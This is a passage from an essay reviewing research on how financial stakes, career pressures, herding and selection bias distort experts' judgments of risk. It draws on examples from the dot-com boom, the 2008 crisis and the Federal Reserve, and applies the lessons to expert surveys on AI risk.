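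Growing investment can also make an expert more worried. In 2024 Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies bubbles, dismissed the idea of a dangerous AI bubble, arguing that Google, Microsoft or Meta could afford an expensive mistake. By January 2026 he had changed his position on the systemic risk, because the companies were spending more than their own cash flow could cover and were drawing in other parts of the economy.

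*Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations*, by Thesmar and Verner, provides the best evidence that professional opinion need not follow prices. They reconstructed an independent equity research firm's stock-market forecasts from 1956 to 2024. The firm expected lower returns when shares had risen a lot and higher returns when shares were cheap relative to earnings, and its forecasts helped to predict what happened next. Surveys usually find the reverse. *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains*, for instance, describes survey data in which people expect higher returns when prices are high relative to dividends.

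Thesmar and Verner also found that the firm's forecasts had little in common with those of professional forecasters in general, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Expertise alone evidently did not protect the firm. Its independence may have helped, or it may have consistently used a method that compared prices with earnings. One firm is not enough evidence to tell which. If the method was responsible, experts paid by an industry could adopt it too, but if independence was responsible, they would have to change employers.

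## How a financial stake changes private belief

The mortgage managers' home purchases suggest that most of them believed in the housing boom, but don't show that their jobs caused that belief. Optimists may have been drawn to mortgage finance. To test whether a financial stake can change a sincere belief, researchers need to assign stakes at random and give people a good reason to report what they really think. Several have done this, after economists worked out why people might deceive themselves.

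### Coming to believe that a dangerous job is safe

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built an early economic model of motivated belief, about workers who take dangerous jobs for the higher wages. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, these workers later persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and so don't buy safety equipment. They do this to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs.

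Suppose that worrying about an accident is as unpleasant for a worker as losing $1,000 a year, and that nothing on sale would make the job safer. Believing the job is safe then brings relief and has no drawback. Later, somebody invents a $200 guard that would prevent $700 worth of injuries. A worker who has come to believe the job is safe will not buy the guard, but would have if they still saw the danger. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a case for safety laws.

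Pay matters in this model because it leads the worker to take the job. The worker then needs to justify that decision, whatever the terms of the contract. A scientist who accepted a large salary to develop a hazardous technology could be in the same position, even if the salary never depended on calling the technology safe.

Real workers seem less deluded than this. Viscusi's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which people in more dangerous industries were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. Viscusi also estimates that American workers earn about $245 billion a year in extra wages for the risk of injury, which they would be unlikely to demand if they thought there was no risk. Viscusi reports in a Cato Institute article that workers at four chemical plants put their risk of an accident at about the published rate.

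This is good evidence against widespread denial of ordinary accidents. But workers see or hear about such accidents often enough to correct their beliefs, which they cannot do with a disaster that has never happened. Denial may also depend on whether people can do anything about the danger. A National Academies publication cites Akerlof and Dickens for the narrower claim that people underestimate dangers they believe they cannot avoid.

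### How denial spreads through a group

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a case in which the danger comes partly from one's colleagues. The members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. If the news is bad, each can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial makes the wait for the outcome more pleasant, because people enjoy hope and suffer from dread, but it also keeps them working on a bad project.

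Suppose a team's project had a 90% chance of turning out well before the team received bad news about it. If everyone works on the project, each member gains 10 if it turns out well and loses 10 if it turns out badly. A fifth of that gain or loss comes from the member's own work and the rest from colleagues' work. Working subtracts 1 from a member's payoff, and hope or dread about the outcome counts for a quarter as much as the outcome itself.

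| | Colleagues accept the bad news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome a realist expects | 0 | −8 |
| Outcome a denier expects | 10 | 8 |
| Emotional gain from denial (a quarter of the difference) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Cost of denial (1 for working, 2 for the damage it does) | 3 | 3 |

If colleagues accept the bad news, the project stops and a realist has little to dread, so denial isn't worthwhile. If they deny it, a realist has to watch them cause a loss of 8, and denial becomes more comfortable. (The denier in the second column expects 8 instead of 10 because people who know they dismiss bad news can't fully trust their own optimism.) The same group could therefore settle into either realism or denial given the same evidence.

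Denial spreads through a group when members who ignore bad news leave their colleagues worse off than if they had responded to it. If a bank's staff keep accumulating subprime CDOs, for example, the eventual losses grow, which gives everyone else a stronger reason to ignore the warning signs. Denial limits itself when carrying on despite bad news helps colleagues, because the truth is then easier to accept. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. The loans still make money, so an employee with overoptimistic colleagues has less to fear from the facts.

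Contagion has to be fairly strong before a group can settle into either state. The exact condition is:

chance of bad news × (payoff if good − payoff if bad) < share of the payoff that depends on others × loss if bad

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Even then, both outcomes are possible only if people's feelings about the future matter to them neither too little nor too much.

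A boom could encourage denial by raising the payoff from success. If the good outcome in the example were worth 13 instead of 10, the emotional gain from denial would be 3.25 even among realists. That exceeds the loss of 3, so the realistic group would no longer be stable. Bénabou also expects more denial when people have few ways to exit, and when a new technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster. In hierarchies, subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' attitude, because they suffer more from their leaders' mistakes than their leaders suffer from theirs.

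The model differs from both kinds of herding because nobody in it copies other people's opinions or fears being wrong alone. If the model is right, a researcher who thinks that rival AI companies will continue regardless has an extra motive to believe that AI is safe, since resigning would not prevent a global catastrophe. Outsiders would share part of that motive, although they usually have less to gain if the technology succeeds.

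The evidence for the group model is mostly suggestive. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. Denial could explain this, but so could ignorance or inertia. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated belief across a whole firm or market, and relied on case studies and official investigations, such as those into NASA's shuttle disasters.

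### Advocates paid to be impartial

Experiments on individuals provide firmer evidence. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first tested 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer and decided whether to approve the company's accounts. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%.

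The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned auditor bias. But the investor's auditors may not be a neutral benchmark, since an investor afraid of overpaying might welcome a harsh verdict. When the auditors made their own valuations, the two groups differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

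In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues separated what people said from what they believed. They recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company. After advising their clients, the agents each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of that figure.

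The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was about as large as the one in their public advice. Sellers' agents had advised that a buyer should consider paying up to $20.0 million, and buyers' agents up to $12.6 million. The agents apparently believed their own advocacy. The accuracy payment did not remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but the experiment could not show this because it had no group without the payment.

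The way the agents were paid made no statistically significant difference to their private bias. Some received a fixed $9, some shared in their client's result, and others hoped that the client would reward them with future business. Even the agents on a fixed fee were biased. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In a third experiment, with another 112 people and fixed fees for all the agents, the two sides' private valuations were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

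Moore and colleagues think that answering to a client influenced the agents more than money did. People who first read evidence on behalf of one side may struggle to reread it impartially. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others, who studied people given opposite sides of a legal dispute. If they are right, the 2003 settlement, which separated analysts' pay from banking revenue, would have left some bias in place for as long as analysts still thought of the companies as clients.

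The agents knew that their roles had affected their valuations, but not by how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought that their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought that theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

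Random assignment makes these results convincing. Optimists could not choose to represent the seller, and neither side had better information, so the role itself must have caused the gap.

But these randomised experiments don't measure how large the effect would be in a real career. The agents were in their early twenties on average, earned a few dollars and finished within one session. The auditors were experienced, but their clients were imaginary. Professionals with reputations to protect might try harder to be objective, but they also spend years among colleagues who share their interests, which could make the bias much larger than a laboratory can produce in an hour. Experience alone doesn't seem to prevent it, since Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged rules on conflicts of interest.

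### Wishful thinking and larger rewards for accuracy

Agents have a client to please, but people may also deceive themselves simply to feel better. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested this by asking people to identify patterns on a screen. In each round, one of two possible patterns carried a threat. If it appeared, a mild electric shock or a loss of money followed one time in three, whatever the participant answered, so the best strategy was to answer as accurately as possible. Wishful thinkers would do worse on the threatening patterns, because they would tend to see the harmless one.

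| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy lost on threatening patterns | Reward for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tilt of one flashed pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 points | €1 or €20 |
| Judge the tilt of one flashed pattern | 221 | Losing money | 16.5 points | £0.10 or £8 |
| Combine eight flashed patterns | 426 | Losing money | 4.3 points | £0.05 or £10 |
| Decide whether more dots are red or blue | 407 | Losing money | 8.5 points | £0.05 or £10 |

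On average, participants correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced their advantage over guessing by almost a third. The effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, so people apparently did more wishful thinking when the evidence was ambiguous.

In the first three experiments, higher rewards made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but did not make them more accurate or less wishful. In the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, a higher reward did reduce wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Paying for accuracy seems to help when people can use the extra effort to get better evidence. An expert estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster may have no way to do that, which would limit what any reward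 for accuracy, including a proper scoring rule, could achieve.

The evidence for wishful thinking about making money is much weaker. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when they described the stakes as losses, but pessimism when they described them as gains. Their review of earlier work includes several weak or null results. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found no self-serving bias in how people updated their beliefs about winning a prize. A meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people predict the outcomes they want, but did not find that they assign those outcomes higher probabilities.

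Mayraz randomly gave participants a stake in a price being high or low, and their predictions leaned towards whichever would pay them more. In the most relevant failed replication, Huseynov and co-authors found the opposite tendency. The evidence is therefore too mixed to assume that experts underestimate risks simply because they hope to get rich. They may be more prone to wishful thinking about losing what a boom has already given them, though none of these experiments tested that. The size of the stake may not matter much, since raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious without significantly increasing their wishful thinking.

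Fear can produce wishful thinking about a hazard even in people with no financial stake in it, as fear of the electric shocks did. People whose work involves persuading others may have a further motive. Engelmann and colleagues cite 2019 research by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele as evidence that people deceive themselves to be more persuasive. Schwardmann, van der Weele and Tripodi later studied debating and found that higher rewards for accuracy did not detectably reduce this self-persuasion. This could matter for a banker selling bonds or a founder raising money, because both would benefit from sounding convinced.

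### Optimism among real investors

Outside the laboratory, people have more time and more at stake, but researchers lose random assignment. Bénabou describes a study by Choi and Lou in which mutual fund managers traded more actively after a good year, as if they had become more confident in their own skill, but did not become detectably less active after a bad one.

*Optimism Shifting* (Cassella, Dim and Karimli, 2024) examines how investors stay optimistic when bad news is hard to avoid. It uses 5.4 million predictions about shares, made by over 190,000 people on an online forum. The forecasters are amateurs who use pseudonyms, so they have no employer or client to please. Each prediction states whether a share will beat the market and over what period, from three weeks to five years.

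Optimists responded less than pessimists to the same bad news about the same share. This difference was about twice as large among forecasters who moved to a longer horizon when they revised their predictions. They could accept that the next few months looked bad while remaining confident about the next few years. The pattern was strongest for small, volatile shares that individual investors tend to own and whose prospects leave plenty of room for optimism.

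Cassella and colleagues found that optimists who extended their horizon after bad news later did worse than optimists who didn't, by about 5% over three months and 7% over a year. This suggests that the longer horizon wasn't only a patient investor's reasonable expectation that a company would recover from a bad quarter, although the researchers could not randomly assign anyone's optimism or stake.

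## Careers, conformity and selection among economists before 2008

Unlike motivated belief, career pressure can distort an expert's judgment even when the expert does not want a particular conclusion to be true. Employers and colleagues form opinions of economists based on their judgments, and those opinions can affect whether even an economist who owns no bank shares gets the next job.

### Why being wrong alone costs more

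Reputational herding means staying near the consensus because a mistake hurts a person's reputation less when others make it too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a sensible manager might copy another manager's investment despite good information against it. This wastes information that investors could have used, but it protects the manager's reputation.

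*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes a model in which two managers consider the same investment, one after the other. Each is either skilled or unskilled, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Skilled managers all receive the same useful information, while unskilled managers receive noise. Once the investment has succeeded or failed, the employers revise their opinion of both managers.

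Suppose that half of all managers are skilled, that skilled managers' information is right 80% of the time and unskilled managers' half the time, and that the investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If employers took each decision as an honest report of what the manager knew, they would give these chances that the second manager is skilled:

| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
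|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

A mistake does little damage to a manager's reputation if other managers make it too. Skilled managers who are misled are all misled by the same information, while unskilled managers make their mistakes independently, so a shared mistake can be a sign of skill. A correct decision also helps a manager's reputation less if colleagues decided differently, because a skilled colleague would have agreed.

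A second manager whose information contradicts the first manager's decision can't tell which of them is right, so disagreeing gives an average reputation of 33% and agreeing gives about 56%. Employers who understand this incentive will realise that the second manager would have copied anyway, so they will learn nothing from the decision and leave their estimate at 50%, which is still much better for the manager than 33%.

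Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required skilled people to share information in this way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, showed that herding generally doesn't require this. Suppose the managers' information is independent, but everyone starts out giving the investment a 60% chance of success. The first manager invests. The second has unfavorable information, which cancels out the first manager's favorable information and leaves the chance at 60%. Employers judge the second manager only by whether the decision turns out to be right, which raises their estimate of the chance that the manager is skilled to 62%, or wrong, which lowers it to 29%. On average, that estimate will be 48% if the second manager invests and 42% if the manager holds back.

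This version seems closer to a boom, when most people already lean towards the favourable answer. A private doubt then has to be strong to be worth expressing. But the same reasoning would make experts exaggerate a danger if the profession already leaned towards alarm, so reputational herding strengthens whatever view is common at the time. It also mainly affects what experts say, so the second manager still thinks failure has a 40% chance and might say so in an anonymous survey.

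Studies of investors' trades have found only modest herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe research on 341 managers who ran 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. If 100 of them traded a typical share, about 2.7 more would be on the same side of the market than if they had acted independently. The figure was 2.5 for a sample of 274 mutual funds and 3.4 for nearly all American mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. Even these small numbers may overstate copying, because funds often react to the same public news. Stock analysts have a better opportunity to herd because they publish their forecasts, while fund managers can rarely see each other's trades in time to copy them.

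*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* argues that people with strong reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake. If so, the most junior members of an expert panel may be the least likely to say they disagree with the rest.

### What got analysts better jobs

Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon tested the career side of this argument in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000). Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, they were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones did.

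Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, asked whether accuracy or optimism helped analysts move to better jobs. They followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000 and recorded who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up, and among equally accurate analysts, those who forecast above the consensus did better than those who forecast below it.

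During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, analysts' careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism than before. Optimism mattered more for analysts who covered companies that their own firm had underwritten, so conflicts of interest are probably part of the reason it was rewarded.

These results only partly fit reputational herding. In that model, analysts stay near the consensus, but the labour market rewarded them for being somewhat above it. This could raise the consensus itself, because if every analyst tries to be slightly more optimistic than average, the average rises until analysts worry more about being proved wrong by the next earnings report than about being less optimistic than their colleagues.

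Hong and Kubik couldn't assign optimism at random, so optimistic analysts may also have been better at winning clients or getting access to executives, and firms may have hired them for that. But these talents presumably didn't become more common in 1996, so they don't easily explain why the reward for optimism grew. It is more likely that employers' preferences changed during the boom.

### Honest advisers who fear seeming out of touch

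Banking fees and the hope of promotion are fairly selfish motives, but in *Advisors and Asset Prices*, Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong (2007) model advisers who exaggerate the value of a new technology even though they care about their clients and dislike lying.

Some of the advisers understand the technology. The others are out of touch and honestly undervalue it, always reporting some fraction *a* of its true value. Clients don't know which kind of adviser they have. Sophisticated clients know that both kinds exist, while naive clients believe whatever they hear.

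An adviser who assesses one project now will later advise other clients on a different one. If the later project is bad, a well-informed adviser will want to warn them against it. But a sophisticated client who suspects that the adviser is out of touch may dismiss the warning as ignorance and invest anyway. An adviser who has already shown that they understand new technology can give the same warning and be believed. This gives well-informed advisers a reason to sound more enthusiastic now than they are.

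An exaggeration costs the adviser *c* times the square of its size, a measure of how much the adviser dislikes lying. The advisers therefore exaggerate when the technology's true value is below *a* but above a threshold:

threshold = a − √(gain from a better reputation ÷ c)

Suppose the technology could be worth anything from 0 to 1, out-of-touch advisers report 80% of its value, and the gain from a better reputation divided by *c* is 0.04. The threshold is then 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

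| True value | Well-informed adviser reports | Out-of-touch adviser reports | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

An out-of-touch adviser can never report more than 0.8, even about a perfect technology, so a well-informed adviser can stand out by reporting 0.8. This takes only a small lie if the technology is worth 0.7. The well-informed adviser does not need to lie to stand out if the technology is worth 0.9, and would have to lie too much if it is worth 0.5.

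Naive clients of the well-informed advisers believe the exaggerated figure and bid the price up to it. Investors with lower valuations can't push the price back down, because the model assumes that nobody can sell short. Hong and colleagues found that overpricing is greatest when the market contains both naive and sophisticated clients. Advisers exaggerate to impress the sophisticated clients, who discount the exaggeration, so overpricing also requires naive clients who believe it.

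The model concerns a technology's value, but the same reasoning could affect what experts say about its risks. A safety specialist might play down a minor danger to avoid seeming ignorant of the technology, hoping that engineers will then listen to a warning about a major one. Policymakers who heard only the reassurance would be in the same position as the naive clients.

Hong and colleagues give several examples from the dot-com years. Merrill Lynch fired Jonathan Cohen, who wrote sceptical reports on internet shares, while Mary Meeker, a prominent enthusiast at Morgan Stanley, prospered during the boom and remained influential after the crash. The fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller, a self-described dinosaur of the old economy, said he had a new understanding of the internet after meeting Andrew Grove of Intel. Such stories are easy to find after any boom, however, and Cohen's dismissal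 could equally be an example of pressure to please companies or of the fear of seeming old-fashioned.

Better evidence comes from analysts whose employers had no investment banking business. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, who found that these firms' recommendations were just as optimistic as the banks'. Many of these firms still depended on trading commissions. But Groysberg and co-authors found that analysts inside mutual funds, which earned neither banking fees nor commissions, made even more optimistic forecasts.

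This is hard to reconcile with the view that banking conflicts caused all of the optimism. But it doesn't show that fear of seeming out of touch caused the rest, because overreaction to good news would have affected fund analysts too. The two explanations make different predictions. In Hong and colleagues' model, advisers exaggerate more when more of their clients are sophisticated, and their private views are less optimistic than the ones they state. Analysts who overreacted to news would give every client the same forecast and believe it themselves.

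### What economists said in time

Academic economists had fewer reasons than analysts to flatter internet companies, but there is little systematic evidence of what they thought in 1999. Years later, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked prominent economists whether plausible expectations of future dividends explained the prices of newly listed internet companies in 1999. William Nordhaus replied that these companies would have needed to earn most of GDP to justify their prices, and that this was clear at the time. Aaron Edlin claimed to have recognised the bubble during the boom. Robert Hall was less dismissive and had argued that eBay's price, at least, was defensible.

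By then everyone knew that prices had collapsed, and Michael Greenstone pointed out that hindsight undermines such judgments. Darrell Duffie thought a poll from 1999 would have been "very interesting". Without one, nobody can say how many of the economists who later called the prices absurd had thought so in 1999.

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for the Federal Reserve's annual symposium, which was partly a tribute to the Fed's retiring chair, Alan Greenspan. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He had expected to argue that financial development had made the world safer, but came to doubt this while working on the paper.

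Rajan argued in part that investment managers earned more for beating their competitors, so they had a reason to take risks that paid a little extra in most years and lost a great deal in rare ones. Investors would see the extra returns but not the risk. Managers also had a reason to herd, because a manager who holds the same investments as everyone else can't do much worse than they do. In a boom, the two behaviors reinforce each other. Rajan warned that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which ones were in trouble, banks might stop lending to one another, which could cause a financial crisis.

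Many participants were unimpressed, and Rajan later said he had felt like "an early Christian who had wandered into a convention of half-starved lions". Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, defended Greenspan's view that new financial products had spread risk more widely and made the system more resilient. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, found the paper's premise misguided and faintly Luddite.

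The reception is consistent with pressure to conform, but it is weak evidence of it. Economists are expected to criticize each other's papers, and Kohn and Summers may have said exactly what they believed. Rajan also had some support. Hyun Song Shin, one of the discussants, shared the concern, and Alan Blinder complained about the severity of the attack. The warning did not ruin Rajan's career, since India later appointed him to run its central bank. But that appointment came after the crisis had vindicated the paper, and a young economist deciding in 2005 whether to give the same warning would have seen only the initial reaction.

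### The Federal Reserve's shared way of thinking

The Federal Reserve had as good a view of American finance as anybody. It had about 2,500 supervisory staff, some 500 economists and close contacts throughout the industry, according to Golub, Kaya and Reay's VoxEU summary of their study, *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*. They read transcripts of the Fed's main policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee. The transcripts run to around 200 pages per meeting, but the committee hardly discussed whether collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) or credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) could endanger the whole financial system, even as the market for them exploded between 2004 and 2006. They conclude that the Fed knew about the risks but was largely unconcerned.

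Federal Reserve officials did not earn fees from mortgage bonds, so any financial motive for their failure to foresee the crisis would have to be indirect. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, offer an explanation that requires no conflict of interest. They argue that the Fed's policy committee understood the economy through macroeconomics, which organises it into quantities such as output, inflation, employment and interest rates. The committee therefore treated foreclosures as a problem for house prices and household spending, and discussed mortgage bonds separately, as part of financial markets. Its members could know that borrowers might default and that banks owned complicated bonds, yet overlook how the defaults could destroy the bonds' value.

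An earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes how the researchers tested this by applying topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to transcripts of the committee's meetings from 2000 to 2008. Macroeconomic topics dominated throughout. The committee discussed housing, subprime lending and the financial instruments separately and never connected them. Its members showed surprisingly little awareness of an economic meltdown even after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

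Topic modelling can exaggerate this kind of separation because it sorts passages by vocabulary, and people use different words for foreclosures and derivatives even when they see how the two are linked. The researchers' close reading of the transcripts supported the same conclusion and is therefore more persuasive evidence than the topic modelling.

Fligstein and colleagues also found that the committee tended to interpret troubling facts favourably and treat anomalies as normal or unimportant. In March 2007 the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the effects of the subprime trouble seemed "likely to be contained". This was badly wrong given who had borrowed against the bonds and how little anybody knew about where the losses were, although it was a reasonable inference from the size of the subprime market relative to the economy.

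A shared training in economics didn't prevent everyone from seeing the danger. In Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, the economist Brad DeLong identifies five participants who broadly understood the situation. They included Janet Yellen, an academic macroeconomist who ran the San Francisco Fed, and William Dudley of the New York Fed, who had spent two decades at Goldman Sachs. A background in finance may have helped Dudley more than it biased him. DeLong was reading with hindsight, and by 2008 the trouble had already started, so this isn't evidence that the five would have warned of the danger in 2005.

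Career pressure may have made it harder for such people to persuade their colleagues. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) studied the committee's earlier history in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* and found that members who dissented had much less influence on policy at later meetings. A member who expects this has a reason to dissent only on the most important occasions, and a danger that may never arise will rarely seem important enough.

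*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) examines what happened after 1993, when the Fed began to publish full transcripts of FOMC meetings after a five-year delay. Members now knew that outsiders would eventually judge what they said. This could have made them prepare more carefully, or made them more reluctant to say anything unusual. To separate the effect of publication from other changes at the time, the researchers compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with long-serving ones. They found evidence of both effects, though better preparation seemed to matter more. Publishing experts' reasoning may therefore improve it overall, but make them somewhat less candid.

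### Employers and outside posts

Some academic economists had ties to financial firms. In *Dangerous Interconnectedness*, Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012) studied 19 prominent financial economists who belonged to two groups that proposed reforms after the crisis, the Squam Lake Working Group and the Pew task force on financial reform. Most had also worked for private financial firms, for example as directors or consultants, and they usually did not mention this work in their academic papers and newspaper articles.

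This shows that readers lacked relevant information, but not that the posts changed anyone's opinion. Showing that would require a comparison with similar economists who had no such posts. Nineteen people chosen for their prominence also don't represent the profession well, since banks are more likely to hire well-known economists. In 2012 the American Economic Association began requiring authors in its journals to disclose significant financial ties to interested parties.

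*Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central bank and university research on quantitative easing, the policy in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Across 54 studies, the central bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation and described the policy more positively in their abstracts. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the university papers did.

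Central bank researchers who found larger effects on output later had better careers. Fabo and colleagues surveyed central banks and found that managers were often substantially involved in producing research. Both findings make it plausible that researchers knew which results their employers preferred.

However, the researchers chose where to work. Economists who believe in monetary policy may be more likely to join a central bank, and those at central banks may know more about how the policy operates. The true effect is uncertain, so the academics' estimates could be the less accurate ones. The study also concerns policies that central banks adopted mostly after 2008 and does not involve an investment boom. It is useful here because the researchers studied much the same question with much the same public data, and their answers still varied with their employer.

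### Economists miss most recessions

A simpler explanation for economists' poor record before 2008 is that they are bad at predicting recessions at any time. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private-sector forecast in April of the preceding year predicted only 5 of 153 recessions. Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would differ from other years, but underestimated how bad it would be until it was nearly over.

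They also failed to predict unusually strong growth, so they weren't simply optimists. An and colleagues suggest that forecasters are slow to accept news of either kind. Official bodies and private firms made virtually identical forecasts, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that employers' interests explain the errors. (It is less awkward for reputational herding, since forecasters who copy one another would also produce nearly identical numbers.)

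An economist can miss a recession without making a mistake. Suppose the economy shrinks by 2% in one year out of ten, without warning, and grows by 3% in the others. The best single forecast is 2.5% growth every year. An unbiased economist would miss every recession, so growth forecasts alone can't show whether economists gave recessions too little weight.

Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that in November 2007 a quarterly survey of professional forecasters put the chance that the American economy would shrink in 2008 at about 3%. House prices had by then been falling for over a year. American output had fallen in five of the previous 40 calendar years, which would suggest a probability of about 12% even without a housing crash, but in only one of the previous 25, or 4%. Forecasters who relied on recent experience could have arrived at 3% without any pressure from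 employers or colleagues. Long quiet periods are enough to make people neglect a risk, and booms often follow them.

The general difficulty of forecasting probably explains why economists failed to predict when the recession would start. It explains less about their views on systemic risk, which didn't require them to name a date. Rajan needed only an argument about incentives to make his warning. Rapid credit growth and rising house prices had also often preceded financial crises when they occurred together. The Fed's committee could have asked who would bear the losses if house prices fell, without predicting that they would. However, forecasters who are slow to predict recessions might have ignored these questions even before a recession that didn't follow a boom, and neither the Jackson Hole discussion nor the transcripts can rule that out.

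### When the average changes but nobody changes their mind

Career rewards can change a profession's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. If optimistic analysts move to the most prestigious firms and sceptical ones leave, those firms' clients will hear more optimism. After Jonathan Cohen left Merrill Lynch, the bank hired Henry Blodget to cover internet shares. Blodget was already well known for his very high target price for Amazon. Merrill's published opinion of the sector became much more favourable because a different person was writing it.

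In an invented example of a composition effect, a survey asks 100 experts for the chance that a technology will cause a disaster. Fifty are academics, who all say 10%, and fifty work in the industry and all say 4%. Some years later, after a hiring boom, the survey again reaches 100 experts, but now 20 are academics and 80 work in the industry. Each group still gives the same answer, but the average falls from 7% to 5.2%.

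| | Academics (10%) | Industry experts (4%) | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 50 | 50 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| After the boom | 20 | 80 | 5.2% | 4.0% |

The average has fallen by 1.8 percentage points, which is the 30-point change in the academics' share multiplied by the 6-point gap between the groups. The median has fallen further. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but it can move abruptly when a different group becomes the majority.

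A composition effect can even hide growing concern. If every academic in the second survey said 11% and every industry expert said 5%, both groups would be more worried than before, but the average would be 6.2%, below the original 7%, and a newspaper could accurately report that experts had become less concerned.

Publishing separate results for the two groups would expose this, as would recalculating the average with the original 50–50 split. Neither would show why industry experts are less worried. The table would look the same whether 30 industry newcomers who had always put the risk at 4% replaced 30 academics in the survey, or those 30 academics took industry jobs and came to believe 4% themselves, perhaps for the reasons that biased the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

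If the 30 academics kept their old opinion after taking industry jobs, however, the overall average would stay at 7% and the industry average would rise from 4% to 6.25%. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by surveying the same named people as they change jobs. This matters for AI because many researchers have moved from universities into companies.

Reweighting keeps a change in membership from being mistaken for a change in experts' views, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group. The original mix isn't necessarily the right one, since the newcomers might know more about the technology than the academics they outnumber.

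## Research funding and judgments of health and safety hazards

Surveys of scientists have found that academics worry more than industry experts about the risks of chemicals, nuclear waste, genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, much as in the hypothetical example. Because these risks involve physical harm, the surveys are a closer comparison for AI safety than the evidence on shares and bonds. They are also harder to interpret than they look, because scientists choose their employers.

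### Toxicologists and animal tests

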